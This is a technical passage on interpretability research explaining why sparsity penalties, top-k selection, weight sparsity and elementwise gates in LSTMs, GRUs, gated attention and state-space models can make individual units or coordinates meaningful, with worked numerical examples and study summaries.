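As the earlier example of a penalised linear network showed, a penalty changes the training objective but not which rotations of the hidden vector leave the outputs unchanged when the next layer undoes them. Top-k selection runs on every input, so rotating the hidden vector before selection would change the outputs even if the next layer undid the rotation.

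An L1 penalty can also shrink without the hidden vector becoming any sparser. For example, halving every hidden entry and doubling the next layer's weights halves the penalty. Designers of sparse autoencoders often prevent this by fixing the length of each output direction at 1. In other networks, weight decay on the next layer limits how far the weights can grow.

### Why sparse axes might be meaningful

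The usual argument is that most concepts are absent from most inputs, so a list of the concepts in an input is short. Under certain conditions, a dataset has only one sparse description, apart from the order and scale of the axes. By this argument, a layer that finds a sparse description must have found the concepts.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) gives exact conditions under which the mathematical step holds. Each data vector is Aa, where the columns of A are m fixed directions and the code a has at most k nonzero entries. The *spark condition* requires that two different codes never produce the same vector, which means that any 2k columns of A are linearly independent. If the codes are also varied enough, any set of m directions that describes the data equally sparsely must be the columns of A, reordered and rescaled.

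For example, suppose all the data lie on three lines through the origin of a plane. With k = 1, three directions can describe the data only if they lie along those lines. With k = 2, any two non-parallel directions can describe every point in the plane, so the data no longer determine the original directions.

The theorem can require a lot of data. For 100 directions and k = 3, about 65 million codes from the paper's random procedure are enough to guarantee a unique description with 99% probability, though fewer may do in practice. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data, showing that under similar conditions small errors in the data lead only to small errors in the directions.

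### Common and overlapping features

Some features are not sparse. A feature present in every input adds 100 times as much to an L1 penalty as an equally strong one present in 1% of inputs, and under top-k it always takes one of the k places. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found attention channels that are almost always active but still have an understandable role. Their values grow steadily through a text, which lets the model attend more to recent tokens.

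An L1 penalty can also favour the wrong axes when features are common. Suppose two features occur independently in a linear layer, each with strength 1 in a fraction p of inputs. With one axis per feature, the average L1 norm is 2p. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the norm is 1.41 whenever at least one feature is present, so the average is 1.41(2p − p²). When p is 0.1, the two averages are 0.20 and 0.27, so the penalty favours one axis per feature. When p is 0.9, they are 1.80 and 1.40, so it favours the rotated axes. The averages are equal at about p = 0.59.

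The features in this example are uncorrelated, yet at p = 0.9 they occur together in 81% of inputs. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows theoretically that frequent co-occurrence, rather than correlation, produces polysemantic units in sparse autoencoders. In the earlier example of French text and dogs, the features were correlated and also often occurred together, so either could explain the result.

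Nested concepts cause a failure called *feature absorption*. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has one direction for animals and a perpendicular one for dogs. Representing a text about a dog then takes two active units, each with a value of 1. If the second direction instead points halfway between the two, a single unit with a value of 1.41 is enough, which lowers the L1 norm and leaves room for another unit under top-k. But the "animal" unit then doesn't activate on texts about dogs, so describing it as a detector of animals is wrong for those texts.

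*Feature splitting* replaces a general unit with several more specific ones, such as separate units for poodles and terriers. In *hedging*, one unit mixes features that tend to occur together. Researchers had linked splitting to very wide autoencoders, but *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* finds that splitting and hedging can both occur in narrow ones. Both result from having to reconstruct the data accurately with a limited code. A sparse code can therefore be optimal without giving each concept its own unit.

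### Polysemantic units that arise by chance

An L1 penalty can leave unrelated features on the same unit even when every feature is rare and there are enough units for each to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this *incidental polysemanticity* in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). They studied a small autoencoder that stores n features in at least n hidden units and applies ReLU only at the output.

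At first, each feature has a small random weight on every unit. The reconstruction loss makes these weights grow in proportion to their size, while the L1 penalty shrinks them all at the same constant rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until one unit represents the feature. With m units, any two features have a 1 in m chance of having their largest initial weights on the same unit. In about half of these cases, those two weights have opposite signs, so one feature makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative. The output ReLU can then distinguish the features, and the loss creates no pressure to move them to separate units.

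With about n²/2 pairs of features, this gives roughly n²/(4m) shared units. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths agreed fairly well with the prediction.

The result depends on the training data, which contained only one feature at a time. If two features that share a unit sometimes occurred together, they would cancel, just as a and b do when a layer stores them as h = a − b. Moving them apart would then reduce the loss. Without the L1 penalty, every rotation of this model's hidden layer would have the same loss, so the penalty creates both the special axes and the chance pairings of features on them. As Shi and colleagues point out, a unit that responds to several features is not enough to show that the layer had too few dimensions.

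In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), a strong L1 penalty harmed task performance, while a weak one left more units polysemantic. A model with no penalty matched the best penalised model when its units started with negative biases, so that only strong inputs activated them.

### Language models trained with sparse activations

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. Their main model has five layers, each with an MLP of 8,192 inner units, and top-k keeps only 8 of these units active on each token. They scored a unit by having a language model describe the texts that activate it most strongly, then use that description to predict which of 20 new texts activate it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

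| Model | Inner units per layer | Active units per token | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, without top-k | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Same loss as the top-k model, without top-k | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Same width as the top-k model, without top-k | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| With top-k | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

All four models apply ReLU, which fixes the axes of their inner layers. Width alone explains little of the improvement. The main drawback of the top-k model is its size, since it needs eight times as many inner units to match the loss of the 1,024-unit model. Across 35 models, the loss was roughly proportional to M^(−0.038)K^(−0.015), where M is the relative width and K the number of active units. By this formula, a model with 8 active units instead of 64 needs about 2.3 times the width to reach the same loss.

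Korznikov and colleagues also trained an MLP with 1,024 units and without top-k selection to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each unit in the smaller MLP drew mainly on about 150 of the original units. One unit combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon". This supports the view that a shortage of units can cause polysemanticity, although the original sparse layer was built to have many specialised units.

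In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied top-k to the hidden state that passes between layers, keeping 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 entries in all but the last two layers. They measured *token entropy*, which is low when a unit's activity is concentrated on a few tokens. Token entropy was between 6 and 7 in the top-k layers, compared with about 9.4 in the earliest layers of the ordinary model. The lower entropy is partly a direct result of top-k setting each unit to zero on most inputs.

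A second measure, *semantic entropy*, fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. It measures how much the tokens that strongly activate a unit vary in their similarity to one another. But the score is also low if the tokens are all equally unrelated, so a low score alone does not show that a unit has one meaning.

Interventions give more direct evidence for a few units. Increasing the activity of one unit associated with numbers made the model write long strings of number words. Another coordinate became selective for the word "work" in nearly every layer. Takahashi and colleagues chose such examples for their low entropy and labelled them by hand, so the examples do not show how common clear units are.

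Top-k hurt performance substantially. In the biggest model, it raised perplexity from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 32.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 37.5% to 27.9% on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning. Guessing would score about 25% on either. These results do not support Takahashi and colleagues' description of the model as competitive with the ordinary one.

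An L1 penalty inside the MLP seems to reduce performance much less. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used one with ReLU gates and made over 99% of the inner activations zero, with what they call "negligible impact" on downstream tasks. Their aim was efficiency, and new GPU code made models with billions of parameters up to 20.5% faster to run and 21.9% faster to train. These figures don't show whether the units are interpretable, since sparsity alone doesn't measure that.

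Two differences may explain why this method hurts performance less than top-k did in Takahashi and colleagues' models. An L1 penalty lets the number of active units vary between tokens, and Cetin and colleagues found that some tokens used orders of magnitude more units than the average. The top-k models also restricted the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer, while Cetin and colleagues' penalty left it dense.

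### Weight-sparse transformers

Sparse weights can also privilege a basis. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on one coordinate and 0 on another. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns these into two weights of about 0.71. A limit on the number of nonzero weights therefore still holds if the coordinates are reordered or separately rescaled, but not necessarily if they are rotated. Because rescaling leaves zero weights at zero, Gao and colleagues could fold the RMSNorm gains into their sparse matrices without adding connections.

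Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. They also applied top-k by absolute value at many points in the network, usually keeping a quarter of the entries. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of units and connections, that could perform the task while all other units stayed at their average values. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits found in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

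One task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Its circuit needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit was active on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.

In a circuit for nested lists, a channel represented nesting depth as an average over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close the list incorrectly, which it did. Successfully predicting behavior on new inputs is stronger evidence for an interpretation than a plausible description of the units.

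These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some activation sparsity improved the combination of capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. More complex tasks still involved concepts spread across several units that also had other functions. The experiments changed weights and activations together, so the 16-fold reduction does not measure the effect of top-k alone.

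Small circuits can also misrepresent the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the earlier work on simple stories and again found smaller circuits in sparse models on most of the tasks tried. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task. The nonsense task required continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one.

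Some units changed meaning when the search removed the rest of the network. One was negative on female names in the reduced circuit but positive on male names in the full model. On prompts with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, while many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. The replication replaced the activations of removed units with zero instead of their averages, which may have made the problem worse. These results are a problem for the search method, but they do not show that sparse training fails to produce interpretable units.

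In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this search by testing one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, and a language model wrote a rule describing where the predictions changed. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. They repeated the test on new text.

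In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed. In the fairest comparison, between two story models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. So sparse training made the original parameters easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable short description.

### Axes fitted after training

A sparse autoencoder applies ReLU with an L1 penalty, or top-k, to new units that it learns from a trained model's activations. These operations fix the axes of the autoencoder's hidden layer, which are not coordinates of the model. If a rotation R changes the model's activations from x to Rx, the autoencoder can keep its hidden units the same by replacing its reading matrix W with WR⁻¹ and rotating its other parameters to match. Interpretable autoencoder units are therefore not evidence that the model's own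 axes are special.

Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of axes. Each inner unit adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the MLP's output, so every output is a weighted sum of at most 8 out of 8,192 known vectors. The researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder to the outputs of one layer, also with 8,192 units and 8 active at a time. Although its assumptions matched the data exactly, the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest learned one was only 0.465, compared with 1 for a perfect match and about 0.24 for randomly chosen directions in this 256-dimensional space.

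The autoencoder nevertheless reconstructed the outputs with a normalised squared error of only 0.038, so accurate reconstruction with few active units was not enough to recover the units that the model used. A *transcoder*, a similar network that predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached a similarity of 0.709 and an error of 0.010. It had more information about the true units because it had to reproduce the layer's computation.

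This failure does not contradict the uniqueness theorem. For 8,192 directions and 8 active units, the random procedure described above would need more than 10²⁹ codes for a 99% guarantee. The theorem also applies to exact solutions, which training may not find. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the directions that autoencoders learn meet the conditions for a unique code. It also argues that the usual encoder, a single linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, may be too limited to find the right code even when the directions are known.

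Takahashi and colleagues raise two practical objections to fitting the axes with an autoencoder after training. If the autoencoder has no unit for a concept, the model may not represent that concept, or the autoencoder may have missed it. Autoencoders with different random starting weights also learn different features from the same model, which makes it hard to follow a feature through training. A top-k language model requires no autoencoder and no matching of units between checkpoints, although retraining the model could still produce different units.

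*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a penalty to top-k autoencoders for image models. Applying L1 only to the entries that top-k discards made the units more interpretable while hardly changing the values that top-k kept. Another version penalises the L1 norm divided by the vector's length, so the autoencoder can't lower the penalty by simply shrinking every entry. This version concentrated activity in fewer units, so the autoencoder lost less accuracy when the researchers later reduced k, but it improved interpretability less than the first version did.

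Fitting new axes is not always necessary. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of ordinary MLP units were as compact as circuits of autoencoder features. They also studied questions that require a model to find a city's state and then that state's capital. Small sets of units represented the intermediate step, and changing their activity changed the answer. The model had no top-k step and used its original axes.

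Gao and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by training a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one. At each layer, a linear map followed by top-k translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's coordinates, and another linear map translates them back. When they changed the sparse channel for quotation mark type and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar intervention on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

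## Elementwise gates in LSTMs and later recurrent networks

Top-k selection multiplies each entry of a vector by 0 or 1. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, use gates that can take any value between 0 and 1. They apply these gates to a memory that they carry from one word or character to the next. LSTMs were a standard choice for language models before transformers, and researchers found single memory cells in them that seemed to track quotation marks, sentiment or grammatical number.

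### One memory cell over three steps

At step t, an LSTM reads an input xₜ and its own previous output hₜ₋₁. Leaving out constant offsets, it computes a forget gate f, an input gate i, an output gate o and a candidate value c̃ for every cell:

fₜ = σ(A₁xₜ + B₁hₜ₋₁)

iₜ = σ(A₂xₜ + B₂hₜ₋₁)

oₜ = σ(A₃xₜ + B₃hₜ₋₁)

c̃ₜ = tanh(A₄xₜ + B₄hₜ₋₁)

The A and B matrices hold trained weights, and the sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The network then updates its memory c and produces an output, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry:

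cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The table follows one cell whose memory starts at 0.

| Step | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Memory | Output gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.02 | −0.50 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −0.60 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −0.24 |

In step 1, the cell stores a value but passes on very little of it because the output gate is nearly closed. In step 2, the forget gate keeps 99% of the value, the input gate blocks almost all of the new candidate, and the rest of the network can now read the cell. In step 3, the forget gate erases 98% of the memory and a new value replaces it. Small differences in forget gate values near 1 matter over long texts. A gate of 0.99 leaves 37% of a value after 100 steps, while a gate of 0.9 leaves about 0.003%.

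The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design from 2014, has no separate memory vector. It updates its output as hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ, so one gate z controls both forgetting and writing. A second gate controls how much of the old output enters the candidate h̃.

Reordering an LSTM's cells doesn't change the network's behaviour if the weights that produce and read them follow the same order. Neither does flipping a cell's sign, if the weights change to match. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), negating the weights that produce the cell's candidate negates its memory and output, and negating the weights that read the output cancels the change. The gates keep their values. Doubling a cell's memory can't be cancelled by rescaling those weights, because tanh(2c) is not a fixed multiple of tanh(c). Permutations and sign flips are therefore the evident symmetries of the cells.

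### The gate without tanh

Since tanh also acts on each cell separately, it could be the only reason the axes are fixed. To isolate the gate, we can remove tanh and keep a memory with a linear readout:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + Wuₜ, yₜ = Vcₜ

Here uₜ is the input, yₜ is the output, and the gates depend only on uₜ. If we change the coordinates of the memory to zₜ = Qcₜ, the same network becomes

zₜ = Q diag(fₜ)Q⁻¹zₜ₋₁ + QWuₜ, yₜ = VQ⁻¹zₜ

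The weights W and V can absorb Q. But the new memory has a separate gate for each cell only if Q diag(fₜ)Q⁻¹ is diagonal for every input. As in the gated layer analysed earlier, Q can mix two cells only if their gates are equal on every input, so if the gates vary independently, Q can only reorder and rescale the cells.

For example, suppose an input sets the gates to (1, 0) and adds nothing to the memory. The memories (1, 2) and (1, 0) both become (1, 0). After the earlier 53-degree rotation, these memories are (−1, 2) and (0.6, 0.8), and both have to become (0.6, 0.8). The first needs gates of (−0.6, 0.4) and the second needs gates of (1, 1), but the same input has to set the same gates for both.

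If all cells share one gate, it multiplies the whole memory by a single number, an operation that has the same form after any invertible change of coordinates. Removing tanh alone therefore leaves the memory with a privileged basis, which sharing the gate as well removes.

This argument does not show that a cell has a meaning, because W can write the same feature into many cells and V can add their values back together.

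### Cells for quotes, sentiment and grammatical number

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time and looked for patterns. One cell tracked line length, starting high and falling with each character until the next newline. Others were active inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and the value of another grew with the indentation of the code.

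The quote cell stayed active for about 230 characters, although training passed gradients back through only 100 steps. A cell needs a forget gate of about 0.997 to keep half its value for that long without new input. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

They also found several forget gates that were above 0.9 almost all the time. Cells with such gates behave almost as if they shared a single forget gate, so these gates do little to separate the cells' axes from one another.

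The researchers could not describe a role for most cells. An informal count found that about 5% of cells in networks of this kind were readable, meaning that they had a role someone could describe. Karpathy and colleagues found their examples by eye and did not ablate them, so their work shows that readable cells exist but not how much the predictions depend on them. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) examined GRU gates cell by cell. One cell's activity seemed to depend on the length of the expression, but the paper describes such results as hard to interpret.

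Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 cells to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte at a time. They then fitted a linear sentiment classifier to the final cell states and found a single cell that predicted sentiment. A threshold on this cell alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used every cell. When they fixed the cell at 1 or −1 during generation, the model wrote positive or negative reviews, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences.

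The classifier had an L1 penalty on its weights, which favours a few cells over a direction spread across many. The penalty may have made the sentiment cell easier to find, but it does not explain why a threshold on that cell alone worked so well.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) provide the most complete evidence in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They tested whether an LSTM trained on Wikipedia gives the verb the right form in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where a singular noun separates a plural subject from its verb. The model had two layers of 650 units, and they set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time.

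Removing one unit lowered accuracy on such sentences with plural subjects from 92.0% to 48.0%, which is about chance. Removing another lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% on those with a singular subject and a plural intervening noun. Neither removal greatly affected accuracy on sentences whose subject had the other number.

At the subject, each number unit's forget gate clears the old value and its input gate lets in the new one. The forget gate then stays near 1 while the input gate closes, so a second noun cannot overwrite the stored number. The output gate opens just before the verb. A third unit stays active from the subject to the verb, even across other nouns and verbs. It helps keep the stored number in place through unusually strong positive weights to the number units' forget gates and strong negative weights to their input gates. The key findings also held in models that Lakretz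 and colleagues trained with different random seeds.

Removing any single unit from the same network did little damage on easy sentences, where nothing, or only a short phrase such as "most probably", came between the subject and the verb. With the slightly longer "openly and deliberately", removing the relevant number unit lowered accuracy from about 99% to about 80%. Many units held the grammatical number of the most recent noun, and Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of them in the second layer. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten units did.

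### Counting in single cells

LSTM cells can also count. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a cell that adds 1 for every "a" and subtracts 1 for every "b" while its forget and input gates are at 1. On "aaabbb", its memory is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and then 0, and a final value of 0 means the string has as many "a"s as "b"s. Closing only the input gate holds the count, and closing both gates resets it to 0.

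A GRU cannot count without limit in this way. Its new value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it never leaves that range. An LSTM whose input gate always equals one minus its forget gate has the same limitation.

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten cells, to recognise strings of n "a"s followed by n "b"s, with n up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to n = 256, but the GRU wrongly accepted strings with one extra "b" when n was only 39. On random test strings, the LSTM was 100% accurate and the GRU 87.0%. In a second task that also required n "c"s, two of the LSTM's cells clearly acted as counters, while the GRU's cells were much harder to interpret.

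The LSTM's counters were imprecise because their gates never quite reached 0 or 1. If a cell adds 0.99 for each "a" but subtracts 0.98 for each "b", its count is too high by 1 after 100 of each. This kind of drift explains why the LSTM began to accept strings with an extra "b" at larger n.

GRUs also have elementwise gates and tanh, so their axes are fixed too. The difference in readability therefore comes from what a single cell can compute.

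### Sentiment spread across cells

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested how much sentiment information lies outside Radford and colleagues' sentiment cell. They trained new classifiers on the original model's final cell states, with and without that cell. The table shows the percentage of reviews or sentences classified correctly in four datasets.

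| Cells available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment cell | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment cell only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

They also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 cells, and most did better than the sentiment cell alone. So the other cells together contain almost all the sentiment information needed for classification.

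This is consistent with the finding that the sentiment cell affects the text the model generates. A retrained classifier can use any information in the cells, including information the language model does not use. A hundred cells can also hold more information than one, so their better accuracy does not show that the sentiment cell is ordinary.

Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the model and again found a sentiment cell, but with the opposite sign. Both signs are equally possible because of the sign-flip symmetry. They also lowered the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17% by adding "Wonderful" to the end of each test sentence from the Stanford dataset. The final cell states therefore depend heavily on the latest words, which fits Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment cell as a running estimate of local sentiment.

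In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues analysed whole hidden states instead of single cells. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and other recurrent networks to classify reviews, then searched for fixed points, states that barely change when the network receives a zero input. In each network, about 500 fixed points lay roughly along a curve. Positive words moved the state one way along this curve, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. Such a curve is called a *line attractor*, and the state's position along it acts as a running total of sentiment.

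Near a fixed point, the network's update is approximately linear. Maheswaranathan and colleagues split it into modes, each of which is multiplied by a factor λ with each word and lasts about 1/|ln λ| words, so a mode with λ = 0.999 lasts about 1,000 words. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode lasted about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review had 175 words. Two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state.

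Recurrent networks without gates mostly used the same mechanism, so it does not depend on gating. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) confirmed the mechanism in a GRU trained on an artificial task. With more categories, the line becomes a surface or a higher-dimensional shape. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), N classes require N − 1 dimensions, so three classes would form a triangle.

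In these networks, the meaningful variable is a direction in the hidden state, and the activity of single units looked uninterpretable. But principal components and modes rotate with the coordinates, so finding them does not show how many cells contribute to that direction. One could find this out by measuring how much each cell contributes to the slowest mode.

### No comparison with rotated cells

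None of these studies of recurrent networks tested whether native cells are more meaningful than randomly rotated directions. Lakretz and colleagues and Donnelly and Roegiest compared units with random sets of other units. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used random directions, but only to check that the slowest mode lined up with the curve of fixed points. The rotation control comes from work on image networks, where *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found that rotation reduced interpretability in networks trained on two datasets.

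The result is hard to predict for the sentiment cell. A random rotation would give each of the 4,096 new coordinates about 1/64 of that cell's value. If the other cells vary about as much as the sentiment cell, no rotated coordinate should classify sentiment nearly as well as the original cell. But if sentiment accounts for most of the variation, as it does in Maheswaranathan and colleagues' networks, many rotated coordinates could classify it well.

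Even a clear advantage for native cells could come from the optimiser rather than the gates. Radford and colleagues trained with Adam, and Karpathy and colleagues used RMSProp. Both optimisers adapt the step size for each weight. A better test would use an optimiser that treats all directions alike, and compare networks that have a separate gate for each cell with networks whose cells share a gate.

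### Why flags and counters may need their own cells

An elementwise gate is most useful when a network has to erase one stored value and keep another. For example, a closing quotation mark should reset the flag that marks quoted text but not the position in the line. If each value has its own cell, the network only needs to close one forget gate.

Suppose instead that the network stores the flag along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the line position along (−0.8, 0.6). If both have the value 1, the memory is (−0.2, 1.4). Erasing only the flag should leave (−0.8, 0.6), which would require forget gates of 4 and about 0.43. Since no gate can exceed 1, the network would have to write a correction that depends on the stored values, which is much more complicated than keeping each variable in its own cell.

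Features that the network uses immediately, or never has to erase separately, create less pressure of this kind. This fits Lakretz and colleagues' model, where two units held grammatical number across long gaps but many held it across short ones. Counting also works better in a single cell, because fully open or closed gates keep the count accurate, and a count spread across several cells would require them to stay synchronized.

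The same idea might explain why sentiment appeared in one cell in Radford and colleagues' model but looked spread out in the networks with line attractors. Radford's model read many reviews in a row and carried its memory across them, so it had to reset sentiment when a new review began. The networks with line attractors read one review at a time and needed to track little besides sentiment. But the models also differed in size, training data and objective, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Quote flags and line counters are unusually easy to spot in coloured text, so researchers may have overlooked cells with less visible roles.

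Keeping an LSTM's memory cells separate is not always best for performance. *RotLSTM* (Velici and Prügel-Bennett, 2021) added trainable rotations that mix the cells, which improved results on some question-answering tasks in preliminary tests.

### Gates in recent recurrent networks and transformers

Some newer recurrent networks come close to the thought experiment. The minGRU (2024) computes its gates from the current input alone and removes tanh from the candidate. In its basic form, the update is hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ Wxₜ, so if the gates vary independently, they fix the axes of the hidden state up to order and scale.

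The xLSTM, also from 2024, combines two types of layer. Its sLSTM layers keep a separate gate for each cell. Its mLSTM layers store a matrix in each head and multiply the whole matrix by one forget gate, which does not single out any axes. But they also apply an elementwise gate to the vector that each head reads from its matrix, which singles out that vector's axes.

Sharing a forget gate across a head is also common in other recent models. The Mamba models in *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) have one gate value per head, as do the Gated DeltaNet layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5. *dQwen3.5* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5 has three of these recurrent layers for every attention layer.

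Elementwise gates have become more common in attention layers. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each coordinate of a head's output by a sigmoid gate computed from the current token. If these gates vary independently, they fix the axes within each head, which ordinary attention leaves free. QuaRot would therefore have to rotate the values at run time, after the gate.

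Qiu and colleagues compared several kinds of gate in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. They also reported the average share of attention that went to the first token.

| Gate on attention outputs | Perplexity | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| One per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| One per coordinate | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One per coordinate, the same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% |

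Using one gate per head achieved nearly 90% of the perplexity improvement from elementwise gates, although it does not privilege a basis within each head. In a 48-layer dense model with 1.7 billion parameters, it achieved less than 40%. The benefit of gating each coordinate separately therefore varies between models.

The gate in the last row is constant once training ends, so it can be folded into the weights. A constant scale adds no nonlinearity, although Qiu and colleagues suggest that added nonlinearity is probably the source of the gate's benefit. The improvement more likely comes from the scale's effect on training, or from chance differences between runs.

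Several large models now use gated attention. The attention layers in Qwen3.5 have a sigmoid output gate, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). All 60 attention layers in Trinity Large, another open model, have elementwise gates (Raschka, *gated attention*). Motif 3 also has elementwise gates, and its technical report (*Motif 3*, 2026) says that they let the model control individual output channels.

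No published work seems to have tested whether those channels have recognisable meanings. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that elementwise gates reduce outliers and increase effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations use. Effective rank stays the same under rotation, so it cannot show whether the native channels are special. *What Layers When* (2025) studied a different set of vector gates in a Llama model but averaged each gate over all coordinates before looking for patterns. *Beyond State Capacity* trained probes on whole gate vectors rather than on individual coordinates.

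*Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (2026) comes closer to examining single units. Its gates control how much of a second attention pass the model adds to each coordinate. In the first layer, the average gate value was 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across coordinates, so the model added much more of the second pass to some coordinates than to others. These values don't show what any coordinate represents.

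Researchers could use Qiu and colleagues' public checkpoints to test directly whether elementwise gates make single channels more meaningful. They could score the attention-output channels on their native axes and after random rotations within each head, in models with and without these gates. If the gates have this effect, the native axes should have a larger advantage over the rotated ones in the gated model. A third model with one gate per head would help separate the effect of the axes from the other benefits of gating.

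## When a diagonal state matrix fixes the coordinates of the hidden state

An LSTM computes its forget gates partly from its own previous output. State-space models don't have this feedback, so for a given input sequence, their memory changes linearly from one step to the next. We can therefore use linear algebra to determine exactly which coordinates the recurrence fixes. Like forget gates, many of these models multiply each entry of the memory by its own number at every step, which fixes the coordinates only if the numbers differ.

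The best-known state-space models belong to the Mamba family. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several large language models that combine Mamba-2 or similar recurrent layers with attention. The recurrent layers keep a fixed-size memory however long the text is.

### One memory in two sets of coordinates

A state-space layer computes

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ, yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here uₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. The transition matrix Aₜ multiplies the previous state, Bₜ maps the input into the state, and Cₜ maps the state to the output.

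We can describe the same state in other coordinates by choosing any invertible matrix Q and defining ĥₜ = Q⁻¹hₜ. Substituting hₜ = Qĥₜ gives

ĥₜ = (Q⁻¹AₜQ)ĥₜ₋₁ + (Q⁻¹Bₜ)uₜ, yₜ = (CₜQ)ĥₜ

Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, point out that almost every matrix becomes diagonal in some basis if we allow complex numbers. Almost every state-space model with a fixed transition therefore has a diagonal version that gives the same outputs for every input, so a diagonal state matrix A may be only a convenient description of the model.

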